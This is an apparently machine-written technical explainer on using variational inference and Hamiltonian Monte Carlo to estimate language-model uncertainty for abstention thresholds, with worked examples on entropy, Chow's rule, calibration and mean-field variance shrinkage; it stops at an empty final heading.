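# Variational Inference versus Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Uncertainty Estimates That Trigger Abstention in Language Models

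## When does uncertainty make a language model decline to answer?

Variational inference (VI) and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) are Bayesian methods for estimating the uncertainty in a statistical model's parameters. VI is approximate and needs relatively little computation, while HMC needs a great deal but is exact given unlimited running time. Researchers have applied both methods to neural networks, the family of models that includes large language models.

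A language model will produce a fluent answer to almost any question, even if its training didn't equip it to answer correctly. An operator who can measure the uncertainty of an answer can withhold it when the uncertainty is too high, which researchers call abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, uses the word for any refusal to answer, including partial answers that express doubt. Here it means only declining a question, or passing it to someone else, because the estimated uncertainty exceeds a limit.

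### Weights, posterior and predictive distribution

A neural network turns an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying by numbers called weights and applying simple nonlinear functions. A large language model has billions of weights, written together as w. Ordinary training looks for one setting of w that fits the training data D well, without accounting for the many other settings that would fit about as well.

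The Bayesian approach keeps that fact. It starts from a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive (often a bell curve around zero for each weight). The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result, which gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights after seeing the data:

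p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the average of the likelihood over every weight setting that the prior allows. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that this average rarely has a closed form and becomes intractable when there are many weights. Anyone who wants a posterior for a neural network therefore has to approximate it. VI uses optimisation to fit a simple distribution to the posterior, while HMC collects samples by moving through weight space using simulated mechanics.

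Even an approximate posterior is hard to compute over billions of weights, so much of the work on language models covers a smaller set of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and a posterior over the adapter alone takes correspondingly less computation.

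Users see a model's answer y to a question x but not its weights, so the relevant quantity is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible answer averaged over the posterior on the weights.

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In words: for every setting of the weights, take the probability it gives to answer y, and count it in proportion to how plausible the data have made that setting. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network either, but a handful of posterior samples w₁, …, w_S gives an estimate:

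p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

Each sample requires another run of the network. The random error is proportional to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs. More samples don't correct a wrong posterior, because the average over draws from a VI approximation converges to the predictive distribution of the approximation rather than that of the true posterior.

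This is simplest when the possible answers form a short fixed list, as with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. In free text, many wordings carry the same meaning, so the probability of a particular string of words mixes uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about the fact (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*).

### Two ways to arrive at fifty-fifty

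A predictive distribution can give "yes" a probability of one half because half of the plausible weight settings give it a probability near one and the other half a probability near zero, or because every plausible setting gives it a probability of one half. Disagreement between settings is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, such as uncertainty about the outcome of a coin toss or about a question whose wording leaves two answers open.

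Entropy puts numbers on the difference. For a set of answer probabilities p the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. With two possible answers it runs from 0 bits, when one of them is certain, to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. An exact identity splits the entropy of the predictive distribution in two:

total entropy = mean entropy of the samples + mutual information

The mean entropy is the average of the entropies of each sample's prediction, and it represents the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the remainder and represents the epistemic part. It is the expected number of bits of information the true answer would give about the weights, which is zero if all weight settings make the same prediction. Here are three cases, each with three posterior samples.

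| Probability of "yes" in each sample | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.00 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 bit | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |

In every row the average prediction is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit, and a system that used only total entropy could not tell the rows apart. In the first row, a prediction of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a prediction of 0.5 has 1 bit. The mean of the three is 0.65 bits, which leaves 0.35 bits of mutual information, shown in the last column. The samples in the second row lie half as far apart as those in the first, but their mutual information is less than a quarter as large, because it grows roughly with the square of the spread.

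More data reduces the epistemic part of the uncertainty but not the aleatoric part. Suppose the three settings in the first row are the only candidates, and ten more training examples of the same question all have the answer "yes". Bayes' rule multiplies the plausibility of the settings by 0.9¹⁰, 0.5¹⁰ and 0.1¹⁰, which gives the first setting 99.7 per cent of the posterior. The mutual information is then close to zero. About 0.47 bits of entropy remain, and more data will not remove them if the first setting is right.

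The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clean than the algebra suggests. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that what counts as irreducible depends on the model's inputs, because measuring an additional feature can remove some of the "irreducible" noise. Adding the missing context to an ambiguous question does the same for a language model. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises the more fundamental objection that on a finite dataset the two terms only estimate the reducible and irreducible parts of the uncertainty, and can estimate them badly. The estimated mutual information is also too low on average when there are few posterior samples, and it is always zero with a single sample, so a comparison between VI and HMC has to use the same number of samples for both.

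Despite these objections, the quantities can still serve as scores. A score can be an adequate trigger for abstention even if it does not measure ignorance correctly.

### The abstention rule

Let u(x) be an uncertainty score for question x, such as the total entropy, the mutual information, or one minus the probability of the most likely answer. The model answers if u(x) < τ, where τ is a chosen threshold, and abstains otherwise. A rejected prediction can still be useful. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies such a rule to identifying molecules, suggests keeping the rejected prediction as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to review.

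Coverage and selective risk describe how the rule performs. Coverage is the share of questions answered, P[u(X) < τ], and selective risk is the error rate among those answered. Suppose a model would get 800 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but the threshold lets 700 through, of which 630 are right. Coverage is then 70 per cent, and selective risk is 10 per cent, compared with an error rate of 20 per cent if the model answered every question. Lowering τ usually reduces both coverage and selective risk. A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting one against the other over all values of τ.

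Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct, so the ideal score would make no errors at any coverage up to 80 per cent. At 90 per cent coverage it would have to include 100 wrong answers, and its accuracy would be 800/900, or 89 per cent. At 70 per cent coverage, the model's accuracy is ten percentage points below the ideal. Part of such a shortfall comes from the score ranking questions in the wrong order, and part may come from noise in the answers that no score can detect.

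Chow's rule is the classic way to set the confidence threshold below which a model abstains. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes it as the optimal strategy when errors and abstentions each carry a penalty. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the model should answer when 1 − p < c. At c = 0.2, it answers when it is more than 80 per cent confident.

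A common way of testing language models gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This in effect sets c at 1, so by the same arithmetic, abstaining never scores better than guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading that reward guesses in this way are a main reason models keep inventing facts.

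Chow's rule assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that 80 per cent of the answers a model gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If half of the answers have an average confidence of 0.95 but only 85 per cent of them are right, while the other half have an average confidence of 0.6 and 60 per cent are right, the ECE is 0.05. The ECE depends on the width of the bins, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg mention.

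A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence on every question has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model can also rank all its correct answers above its wrong ones and still overstate its confidence on all of them. An operator who sets τ by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against that of an abstention will then let through more errors than intended.

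### Refusals that have nothing to do with uncertainty

Language models also decline requests when the answer would be harmful. Policy determines these refusals, so a better posterior would not affect them. For example, a model may be justifiably confident about how to synthesise a nerve agent, but that is not a reason to answer.

Wen and colleagues separate three grounds for abstention: the query itself (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer), the model's knowledge, and human values. The second ground is the one where a system compares confidence in its own answer with a threshold. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 revision puts respect for firm safety boundaries under harm minimisation, and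 truthfulness about the model's uncertainty under honesty.

A count of refusals is a poor measure of how a model handles uncertainty, because models also refuse on safety grounds, and the two kinds of refusal can look the same from outside. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that they partly overlap inside the network. The study used 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unsupported, which a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline on safety grounds, and an answerable version of each. In all six models studied, both kinds of refusal shifted the internal activations in broadly the same direction (the cosine similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical). A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge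 refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, not far above chance. The grounds for refusing became distinguishable mainly in the later layers.

A model may say it cannot answer a question even when it is not uncertain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an extra answer option to a problem can make models say they cannot solve it, even though their reasoning traces contain the right answer. Training also affects abstention. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on questions that lacked a definite answer, and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average. A threshold on a computed score is a different mechanism from a learned refusal,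 and although it can also fail, its failures can be traced to the score.

### What would count as answering too often

The most common form of VI, called mean-field, treats every weight as independent of the others. The resulting distribution is typically narrower than the posterior that HMC samples.

An approximation that understates the posterior's spread can change whether a model abstains. For example, if three samples from the exact posterior give log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of 4, 2 and 0, the corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50, which average 0.79. An approximation with the same centre and half the spread could give log odds of 3, 2 and 1, or probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, which average 0.85. Under Chow's rule with c = 0.2, a model abstains when the probability is below 0.8, so it would abstain using the exact posterior and answer using the approximation.

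But a theoretical case may not carry over to a real network. Many different settings of the weights make identical predictions, so Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that uncertainty about parameters need not track uncertainty about outputs. An approximation could miss much of the spread in the weights in directions that never affect an answer.

Mean-field VI understates the spread of the weights relative to HMC, so a model that abstains on a VI score may answer too often. An exact comparison computes the same score from VI samples and from HMC samples, with the network, prior, training data and threshold τ held fixed. The VI-based model answers too often if P[u_VI(X) < τ] is greater than P[u_HMC(X) < τ] and the additional answers push selective risk above the level that τ was meant to secure.

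## How do the two methods estimate a posterior?

Both methods avoid computing p(D), the intractable denominator in Bayes' rule. VI solves an optimisation problem in which p(D) is only a constant. HMC compares the posterior probabilities of pairs of weight settings, and p(D) cancels from their ratio.

### Variational inference as an optimisation problem

In VI, we first choose a family of distributions q(w). For neural networks, this is usually the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. A network with a million weights then has two million numbers to fit.

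The next ingredient is a measure of how badly q fits. VI normally uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the log ratio between q and the posterior:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ∫ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w | D)] dw

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the distributions gives a different number, and the order used here is called the reverse KL. Variational inference uses this order because the average runs over q, which is easy to sample. The opposite order would need samples from the posterior, which are not available.

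The formula still contains the posterior, and so the unknown p(D). Substituting Bayes' rule separates it out:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ln p(D) − { mean_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) }

The quantity in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. "Evidence" is another name for p(D), and the ELBO can never exceed ln p(D) because a KL divergence is never negative. Since ln p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. For example, if ln p(D) is −100 and the ELBO rises from −112 to −105, the divergence falls from 12 to 5. An analyst can raise the ELBO without knowing ln p(D), but can't calculate the remaining divergence without it. If the ELBO settles at −105, the analyst can't tell whether the remaining gap is small or large.

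The two terms of the ELBO have opposite effects on the spread of q. The mean log likelihood is highest when q puts all its probability on the single best-fitting setting of the weights, which would leave no uncertainty. The KL divergence from the prior rises as q narrows towards a point, so penalizing it keeps some spread in q.

Maximising the ELBO by gradient steps runs into a snag: the average is over q, and q changes with every step. Bayes by Backprop, the algorithm that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), solves this by writing each weight as w = μ + σz, where z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The randomness now sits in z, which does not depend on μ or σ, so ordinary calculus applies to both. To stop σ from going negative, the algorithm stores a number ρ and sets σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). One update goes as follows:

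1. Draw a z for every weight, and compute w = μ + σz.
2. Compute f = ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
3. Find the slope of f with respect to w by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network.
4. Move μ a small step against ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ.
5. Move ρ a small step against (∂f/∂w) · z/(1 + e^(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.

If the fit to the data gets worse on both sides of μ, draws from either side push σ down. The ln q(w) term pushes it up, and σ settles where the two effects balance. The part that takes the most computation, ∂f/∂w, is the gradient that ordinary training also needs.

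The log likelihood is a sum over training examples, so each update can use a small random batch of them (a minibatch) and a share of the prior term. Blundell and colleagues found it worked well to give the first minibatch of each pass about half of the prior term, the next a quarter, and so on. Minibatch gradients are noisy, but the noise largely averages out over the optimiser's many small steps. A pass of VI over the data therefore takes roughly as much compute as a pass of ordinary training.

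### Why the fitted distribution tends to be too narrow

The reverse KL is very sensitive to probability that q places where the posterior has almost none, because the ratio q/p is then enormous. DS 595's *MCMC and Variational Inference* (2026), the notes for a university course on AI methods in science, illustrates this with two bell curves that barely overlap. The reverse KL barely penalizes q for placing almost no probability where the posterior has plenty, because the log ratio is then multiplied by a q close to zero.

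To illustrate the asymmetry, suppose a posterior covers only three regions of weight space. A and C each hold 49.5 per cent of the probability, B lies between them and holds the remaining 1 per cent, and the variational family contains only two candidates, one wide and one narrow.

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | KL in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 | | |
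| Wide candidate | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Narrow candidate | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

VI picks the narrow candidate because the wide one would put a third of its probability on B. The narrow candidate leaves out nearly half of the posterior. If the networks in A answer a question "yes" and those in C answer "no", the exact predictive distribution is close to fifty-fifty and the mutual information is high. But nearly all draws from the narrow candidate answer "yes", so a system using them would not abstain.

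A posterior with a single peak can produce the same effect. When the data constrain a combination of weights more tightly than the individual weights, the posterior is a tilted ridge. A distribution that treats the weights as independent has to be narrower to fit on this ridge, by an amount that depends on how correlated the weights are.

None of this establishes how uncertain a network's predictions will be, because they combine many weights through a nonlinear function. Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, report that VI instead tends to overestimate the uncertainty of predictions compared with HMC, and that the uncertainty often fails to rise where data are sparse.

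### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one iteration at a time

HMC is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Such methods generate a chain of weight settings, each from the one before, so that the share of the chain spent in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. The simplest of them, random-walk Metropolis, proposes a small random change to the weights. It always accepts a change to a more probable setting, and accepts a change to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new setting's posterior probability divided by the current setting's.

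A random walk keeps doubling back, so its typical distance from the start grows only as the square root of the number of steps. Travelling ten step-lengths therefore takes about a hundred steps. HMC gives the weights momentum so that successive steps keep going the same way. Physicists devised it in 1987 to simulate quantum fields, and Radford Neal then applied it to neural networks. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) is the standard account.

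Neal's picture is a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The position of the puck is the weight setting w, and the height of the surface is U(w) = −ln [p(D | w) p(w)], so plausible settings lie in the valleys. The puck also has a momentum r, with one component for each weight. Its total energy is E(w, r) = U(w) + ½ Σ r². An iteration has three stages:

1. Draw every component of r afresh from a standard bell curve, which gives the puck a random push.
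2. Simulate the slide with L leapfrog steps of size ε. Each step updates the momentum by half a step, r ← r − (ε/2)∇U(w), then the position by a full step, w ← w + εr, then the momentum by another half step using the slope at the new position.
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)). After a rejection, the chain stays where it was and counts the old setting again.

If a single weight has a standard normal posterior, then U(w) = w²/2 and the slope at w is w. The simulation starts at w = 0 with r = 1 and uses ε = 0.3. The slope at zero is zero, so the first half step leaves r at 1. The position then moves to 0.3, and the last half step lowers r to 1 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.955. The energy rises from 0.500 to 0.501, so the acceptance probability is 99.9 per cent.

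HMC rejects some proposals because it simulates the frictionless slide in finite steps, which introduces error. An exact simulation would conserve energy, and HMC would accept every proposal. In a harder example of Neal's, with two weights correlated at 0.95, 25 leapfrog steps of size 0.25 raise the energy by 0.41, so the acceptance probability is 66 per cent.

The order of the half steps matters because updating position and momentum together, as Euler's method does, makes the puck in the one-weight example spiral out to infinity. The simple acceptance rule is correct only because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume in the combined space of positions and momenta.

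Neal compares HMC with random-walk Metropolis on a 100-dimensional normal distribution whose standard deviations range from 0.01 to 1. Given equal computing time, HMC's error is about a tenth of the random walk's for most of the means. Neal also derives how computing time grows with the number of dimensions d, under the simplifying assumption that extra dimensions are independent copies of the existing ones. It grows as d^(5/4) for HMC and as d² for the random walk. An increase from a thousand weights to a million would then multiply HMC's computing time by about 5,600 and the random walk's by a million.

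These gains depend on tuning. The narrowest direction of the posterior limits ε. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the simulation becomes unstable once ε exceeds 2s. The widest direction determines how long the slide should last, and a slide that lasts too long turns back toward its starting point. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes that most probabilistic programming libraries now default to the no-U-turn sampler, a version of HMC that sets L automatically.

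### What "asymptotically exact" promises

The claim that HMC is exact in the limit rests on two properties. First, if the current weight setting is a draw from the posterior, so is the next one, because neither the fresh momentum nor the accept-or-reject rule changes the distribution. Second, the chain can normally reach every part of weight space from every other. Averages over the chain therefore converge to averages over the true posterior, whatever its shape. VI has no such guarantee, since running it for longer only brings it closer to the best approximation in the chosen family of distributions.

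The guarantee does not cover chains of finite length. The early part of a chain depends on where it started, so practitioners discard it as burn-in. Later draws are correlated with their neighbours, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. If it takes 50 iterations for draws to become roughly independent, 1,000 draws are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and S in the 1/√S rule for the error of a predictive average should be 20.

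A more serious failure occurs when the chain never visits a region. The puck rarely has enough energy to cross a high ridge between two valleys, so *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* describes HMC as a local sampler. Neal points out that the largest workable ε can also differ from region to region, so a step size that seems fine in one valley may be unstable in another that holds much of the probability. The chain then almost never enters the second valley, and the problem does not show up in the acceptance rate.

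A short HMC run may explore only part of the posterior, in which case it underestimates the posterior's spread. Mean-field VI usually underestimates the spread too, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that VI got it right.

The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and compute a statistic called R-hat for each quantity of interest. R-hat is the variance of all the pooled draws divided by the average variance within a chain. Suppose two chains each have a variance of 1, one centred on −2 and the other on 2. The pooled variance is 1 + 4 = 5, so R-hat is 5 (some software reports the square root, 2.2). If both chains had sampled the same region, R-hat would be close to 1.

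R-hat depends on the quantity it is computed for. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) computed it for both individual weights and predicted probabilities on test examples. For abstention, the relevant measure is how well the chains agree on the predictions.

An R-hat of 1 doesn't prove convergence, since every chain may have missed the same region. A high R-hat isn't necessarily easy to fix either. Neal warns against pooling chains that are stuck in different regions. If one region holds 90 per cent of the posterior and another holds 10 per cent, but two of four chains ended up in each, the pooled sample gives the regions equal weight because of where the chains started, not because of the data.

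### Why HMC needs the whole dataset

The height U(w) is a sum over all training examples, and each leapfrog step computes the slope of U at a new point. A trajectory of 100 steps therefore takes about 100 passes over the data to propose one new weight setting. Using a minibatch for each slope, as VI does, would seem an obvious way to reduce the computation.

Betancourt (2015), in *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling*, argues that this destroys the property that justifies HMC's extra computation. The paper first considers using one minibatch per trajectory, with its slope scaled up to stand in for the full dataset. The puck then accurately follows the minibatch's surface instead of the full dataset's. Reducing ε removes the error from simulating in steps, but not the difference between the two surfaces.

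Betancourt's example estimates an unknown mean from 500 observations with a standard deviation of 2. These numbers imply that the exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.09. They also imply that a trajectory based on only 10 of the observations circles a point typically 0.6 from the centre of the exact posterior, or about seven posterior standard deviations. With 250 observations, the typical offset is still about one posterior standard deviation, and the computation is only halved.

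Drawing a new minibatch at every leapfrog step helps, because some of the errors cancel. They cancel completely only if the average of the minibatch slopes along the trajectory equals the full slope. Running through all the minibatches in order and then in reverse can ensure this, but it uses the whole dataset and so saves no computation.

As the number of dimensions grows, the minibatch gradient drifts further from the true gradient unless the data also become more redundant. Restoring the accept-or-reject step does not fix this, because the energy errors are so large that the sampler rejects nearly every proposal. Omitting the step keeps the chain moving but biases the results.

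The argument does not apply to highly redundant data, where a small sample contains nearly the same information as the whole. Betancourt doubts that many hard problems have such data. Fine-tuning a language model may well not be such a case, since a LoRA adapter can have far more parameters than there are fine-tuning examples. The later *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) accepts that naive subsampling spoils the scaling of HMC, but proposes two more careful versions that still use only part of the data.

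### Samplers that work with minibatches

Most attempts to sample the posteriors of large networks accept some bias in exchange for speed. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), from Welling and Teh's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011), takes the minibatch update of ordinary training and adds random noise η to it:

Δw = (ε/2) [∇ ln p(w) + (N/n) Σ ∇ ln p(xᵢ | w)] + η

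Here N is the number of training examples, n is the number in the minibatch xᵢ, and η has variance ε. Without η, the weights would approach a single best setting instead of continuing to move around it.

The update contains the intended noise η and unwanted noise from the minibatch. The variance of the minibatch noise is proportional to ε², so cutting ε by a factor of ten reduces it a hundredfold, while the variance of η falls only tenfold. As ε approaches zero, the minibatch noise becomes negligible compared with η. The chance that an accept-or-reject step would reject a move also becomes negligible, which is why Welling and Teh omit that step. But a smaller ε also makes the moves smaller, so the chain explores more slowly. The usual remedy is to fix ε at a small value, which leaves some of the bias permanently in place.

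SGLD has no momentum and so explores by a random walk. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, set out to put the momentum back. They first prove that HMC with minibatch slopes no longer has the posterior as its long-run distribution. The noise acts like a gusty wind on the puck: it keeps adding energy, and the distribution spreads out without limit. Their algorithm, SGHMC, adds friction to drain off the energy that the noise puts in. The momentum update becomes

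r ← r − ε∇Ũ(w) − εCr + noise of variance 2ε(C − B)

where ∇Ũ is the minibatch slope, C is the friction and B is an estimate of the minibatch noise. If B is right and ε is very small, the long-run distribution is the posterior again. On a simulated distribution with two peaks, SGHMC came close to the truth, while the version without friction was far off unless Chen and colleagues added a full accept-or-reject step.

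In HMC, simulation errors lead the accept-reject step to reject more proposals, so an analyst who sees a low acceptance rate knows to reduce ε. SGLD and SGHMC drop this step, so the same errors enter the samples uncorrected, and there is no acceptance rate to reveal them.

In stochastic-gradient samplers, leftover minibatch noise tends to make the sampled distribution too wide, while slow exploration makes it too narrow. If such a sampler shows more spread than VI, VI may be too narrow or the sampler too wide, and telling which requires a comparison with full HMC.

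### What a usable sample costs

Counting passes over the training data puts the methods on a common scale.

| Method | Passes before the first usable draw | Passes per further independent draw | Error left after unlimited running |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI (Bayes by Backprop) | About one training run | None | The gap between the posterior and the best member of the family |
| HMC | Burn-in, at L passes per iteration | Hundreds to tens of thousands | None, if the chain can reach every region |
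| SGLD and SGHMC with fixed ε | Burn-in, at one pass or less per draw | From about one to dozens in easy cases | Bias from the step size and the minibatch noise |

Once VI has fitted μ and σ, drawing the weights again requires only new random numbers. Answering a question with a given number of draws takes the same amount of compute under every method.

For HMC, Neal suggests starting with L = 100 on a problem that looks fairly difficult, and trying 1,000 if successive draws remain strongly correlated. If L is 100 and reaching an independent setting takes five iterations, each usable draw takes 500 passes, and 30 draws take 15,000. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes a handful. The figure for HMC is higher on modern networks, where Izmailov and colleagues put it at up to tens of thousands of passes for a single sample.

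Welling and Teh estimate that SGLD needs on the order of N/n steps to cross the posterior, which is one pass over the data. Their estimate leaves out a constant. For the minibatch noise to have a hundredth of the variance of the added noise, the same formula gives a few dozen passes, and more if the posterior is much wider in some directions than in others. Chen and colleagues ran SGLD and SGHMC for 800 passes on a small network that classifies handwritten digits and discarded the first 50 draws. Both samplers produced fewer errors on test images than ordinary training did.

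Thiagarajan and colleagues combine VI with HMC to try to get some of HMC's accuracy with less computation. They first fit the whole network with VI and measure how strongly each weight affects the predictions. HMC then samples only the influential weights, while the rest stay fixed at their VI means. This makes HMC feasible for networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters. However, the method relies on VI to identify the weights that matter, and the result omits any uncertainty the fixed weights would have contributed.

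## Does mean-field inference understate uncertainty in predictions too?

Mean-field VI understates uncertainty about individual weights, but abstention depends on the uncertainty of predictions. In Bayesian linear regression, mean-field predictions are on average too uncertain for inputs that resemble the training data, and too certain in directions that the data barely constrain. Both the exact posterior and the mean-field fit have closed formulas in this model, so comparing them requires no sampler and raises no doubts about convergence.

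### The variance of a single weight

Suppose the posterior over d weights is a Gaussian with covariance matrix V. The diagonal entry Vᵢᵢ is the variance of weight i, called its marginal variance, and the off-diagonal entries record how pairs of weights vary together. The inverse of V is the precision matrix, Λ. A mean-field Gaussian has only a mean and a variance sᵢ² for each weight. Inserting both distributions into the reverse KL divergence gives one term that is smallest when the means agree, and another that depends on the fitted variances:

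½ Σᵢ (Λᵢᵢ sᵢ² − ln sᵢ²) + constant

The first part grows as the approximation widens and the second grows as it narrows. At the minimum the slope with respect to sᵢ² is zero, so Λᵢᵢ − 1/sᵢ² = 0 and

sᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ

The formula inverts the whole matrix V before taking the reciprocal of the i-th diagonal entry. The result equals Vᵢᵢ only if weight i is uncorrelated with all the others.

For a Gaussian, 1/Λᵢᵢ is the variance of weight i when every other weight is known. By the law of total variance, Vᵢᵢ is the sum of 1/Λᵢᵢ and the variance of weight i's conditional mean given the other weights. Mean-field VI includes only the first term, so sᵢ² = 1/Λᵢᵢ. The second term can't be negative, so sᵢ² never exceeds Vᵢᵢ, and it is smaller whenever the other weights carry information about weight i.

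If two weights each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, the variance of either weight given the other is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Mean-field VI gives each weight this smaller variance, so the fitted standard deviation is 0.44 instead of the true value of 1.

Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, studied this result in models where each hidden value depends on the one before. Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*, report that if each value is λ times its predecessor plus noise, the fitted variance for a pair of successive values is 1 − λ² times the true variance, or 19 per cent of it at λ = 0.9 and 0.2 per cent at λ = 0.999. The approximation becomes more overconfident as the dependence it ignores gets stronger, so Turner and Sahani warn that the uncertainty can look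 smallest where the approximation is poorest.

Real posteriors are rarely Gaussian, but the formula also applies approximately to some that aren't. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, prove that in regular parametric models with enough data, the mean-field fit is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter values that fit the data best. Its centre is then almost as good as an exact method would give, but its spread is still too small. Their theory assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing dataset, which poorly describes a neural network with more weights than training examples.

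### Variances, precisions and entropy cannot all be right

The marginal variances are one measure of a posterior's uncertainty. Another is the determinant of V, called the generalised variance, which measures the volume the posterior occupies and, for a Gaussian, determines its entropy. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that if the weights are correlated, an approximation that treats them as uncorrelated can match at most one of the marginal variances, the diagonal precisions Λᵢᵢ and the generalised variance. The proof uses only the properties of covariance matrices, so it also holds for non-Gaussian posteriors and however the approximation was chosen. The options for the two-weight example are as follows.

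| | Variance of each weight | Precision of each weight | Generalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 5.26 | 0.19 |
| Approximation matching the variances | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approximation matching the precisions | 0.19 | 5.26 | 0.036 |
| Approximation matching the entropy | 0.44 | 2.29 | 0.19 |

Ordinary VI produces the third row, and minimising the KL divergence in the opposite order would produce the second. A family of measures called Rényi divergences lies between these two. For a Gaussian posterior, the fitted variances rise steadily along this family, and exactly one member matches the entropy, but which one depends on the posterior. Margossian and colleagues also examine divergences that compare the slopes of the two log densities. With these, the fitted variances can collapse to zero or grow to infinity.

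Margossian and colleagues tested five non-Gaussian problems with between 2 and 103 dimensions. They found that the ordering of the divergences by fitted entropy held on all five, but the ordering by fitted variance held on only two. An earlier paper, *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023), found that mean-field VI does not understate every variance on non-Gaussian problems, although it understated them on average in the examples studied.

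A fit can also look nearly perfect when judged by its entropy per weight, even though its variances are much too small. Margossian and Saul split the entropy error into two opposing effects. Shrinking the variances lowers the entropy, and ignoring the correlations raises it. For a Gaussian, the first effect is always larger, but sometimes only slightly. In the two-weight example, the fitted entropy is 1.2 bits too low, or 0.6 bits per weight. With a thousand weights that all have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, mean-field VI makes every variance about ten times too small, but by their formula the entropy is only 5.8 bits too low in total, or about 0.006 bits per weight.

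### From weights to predictions

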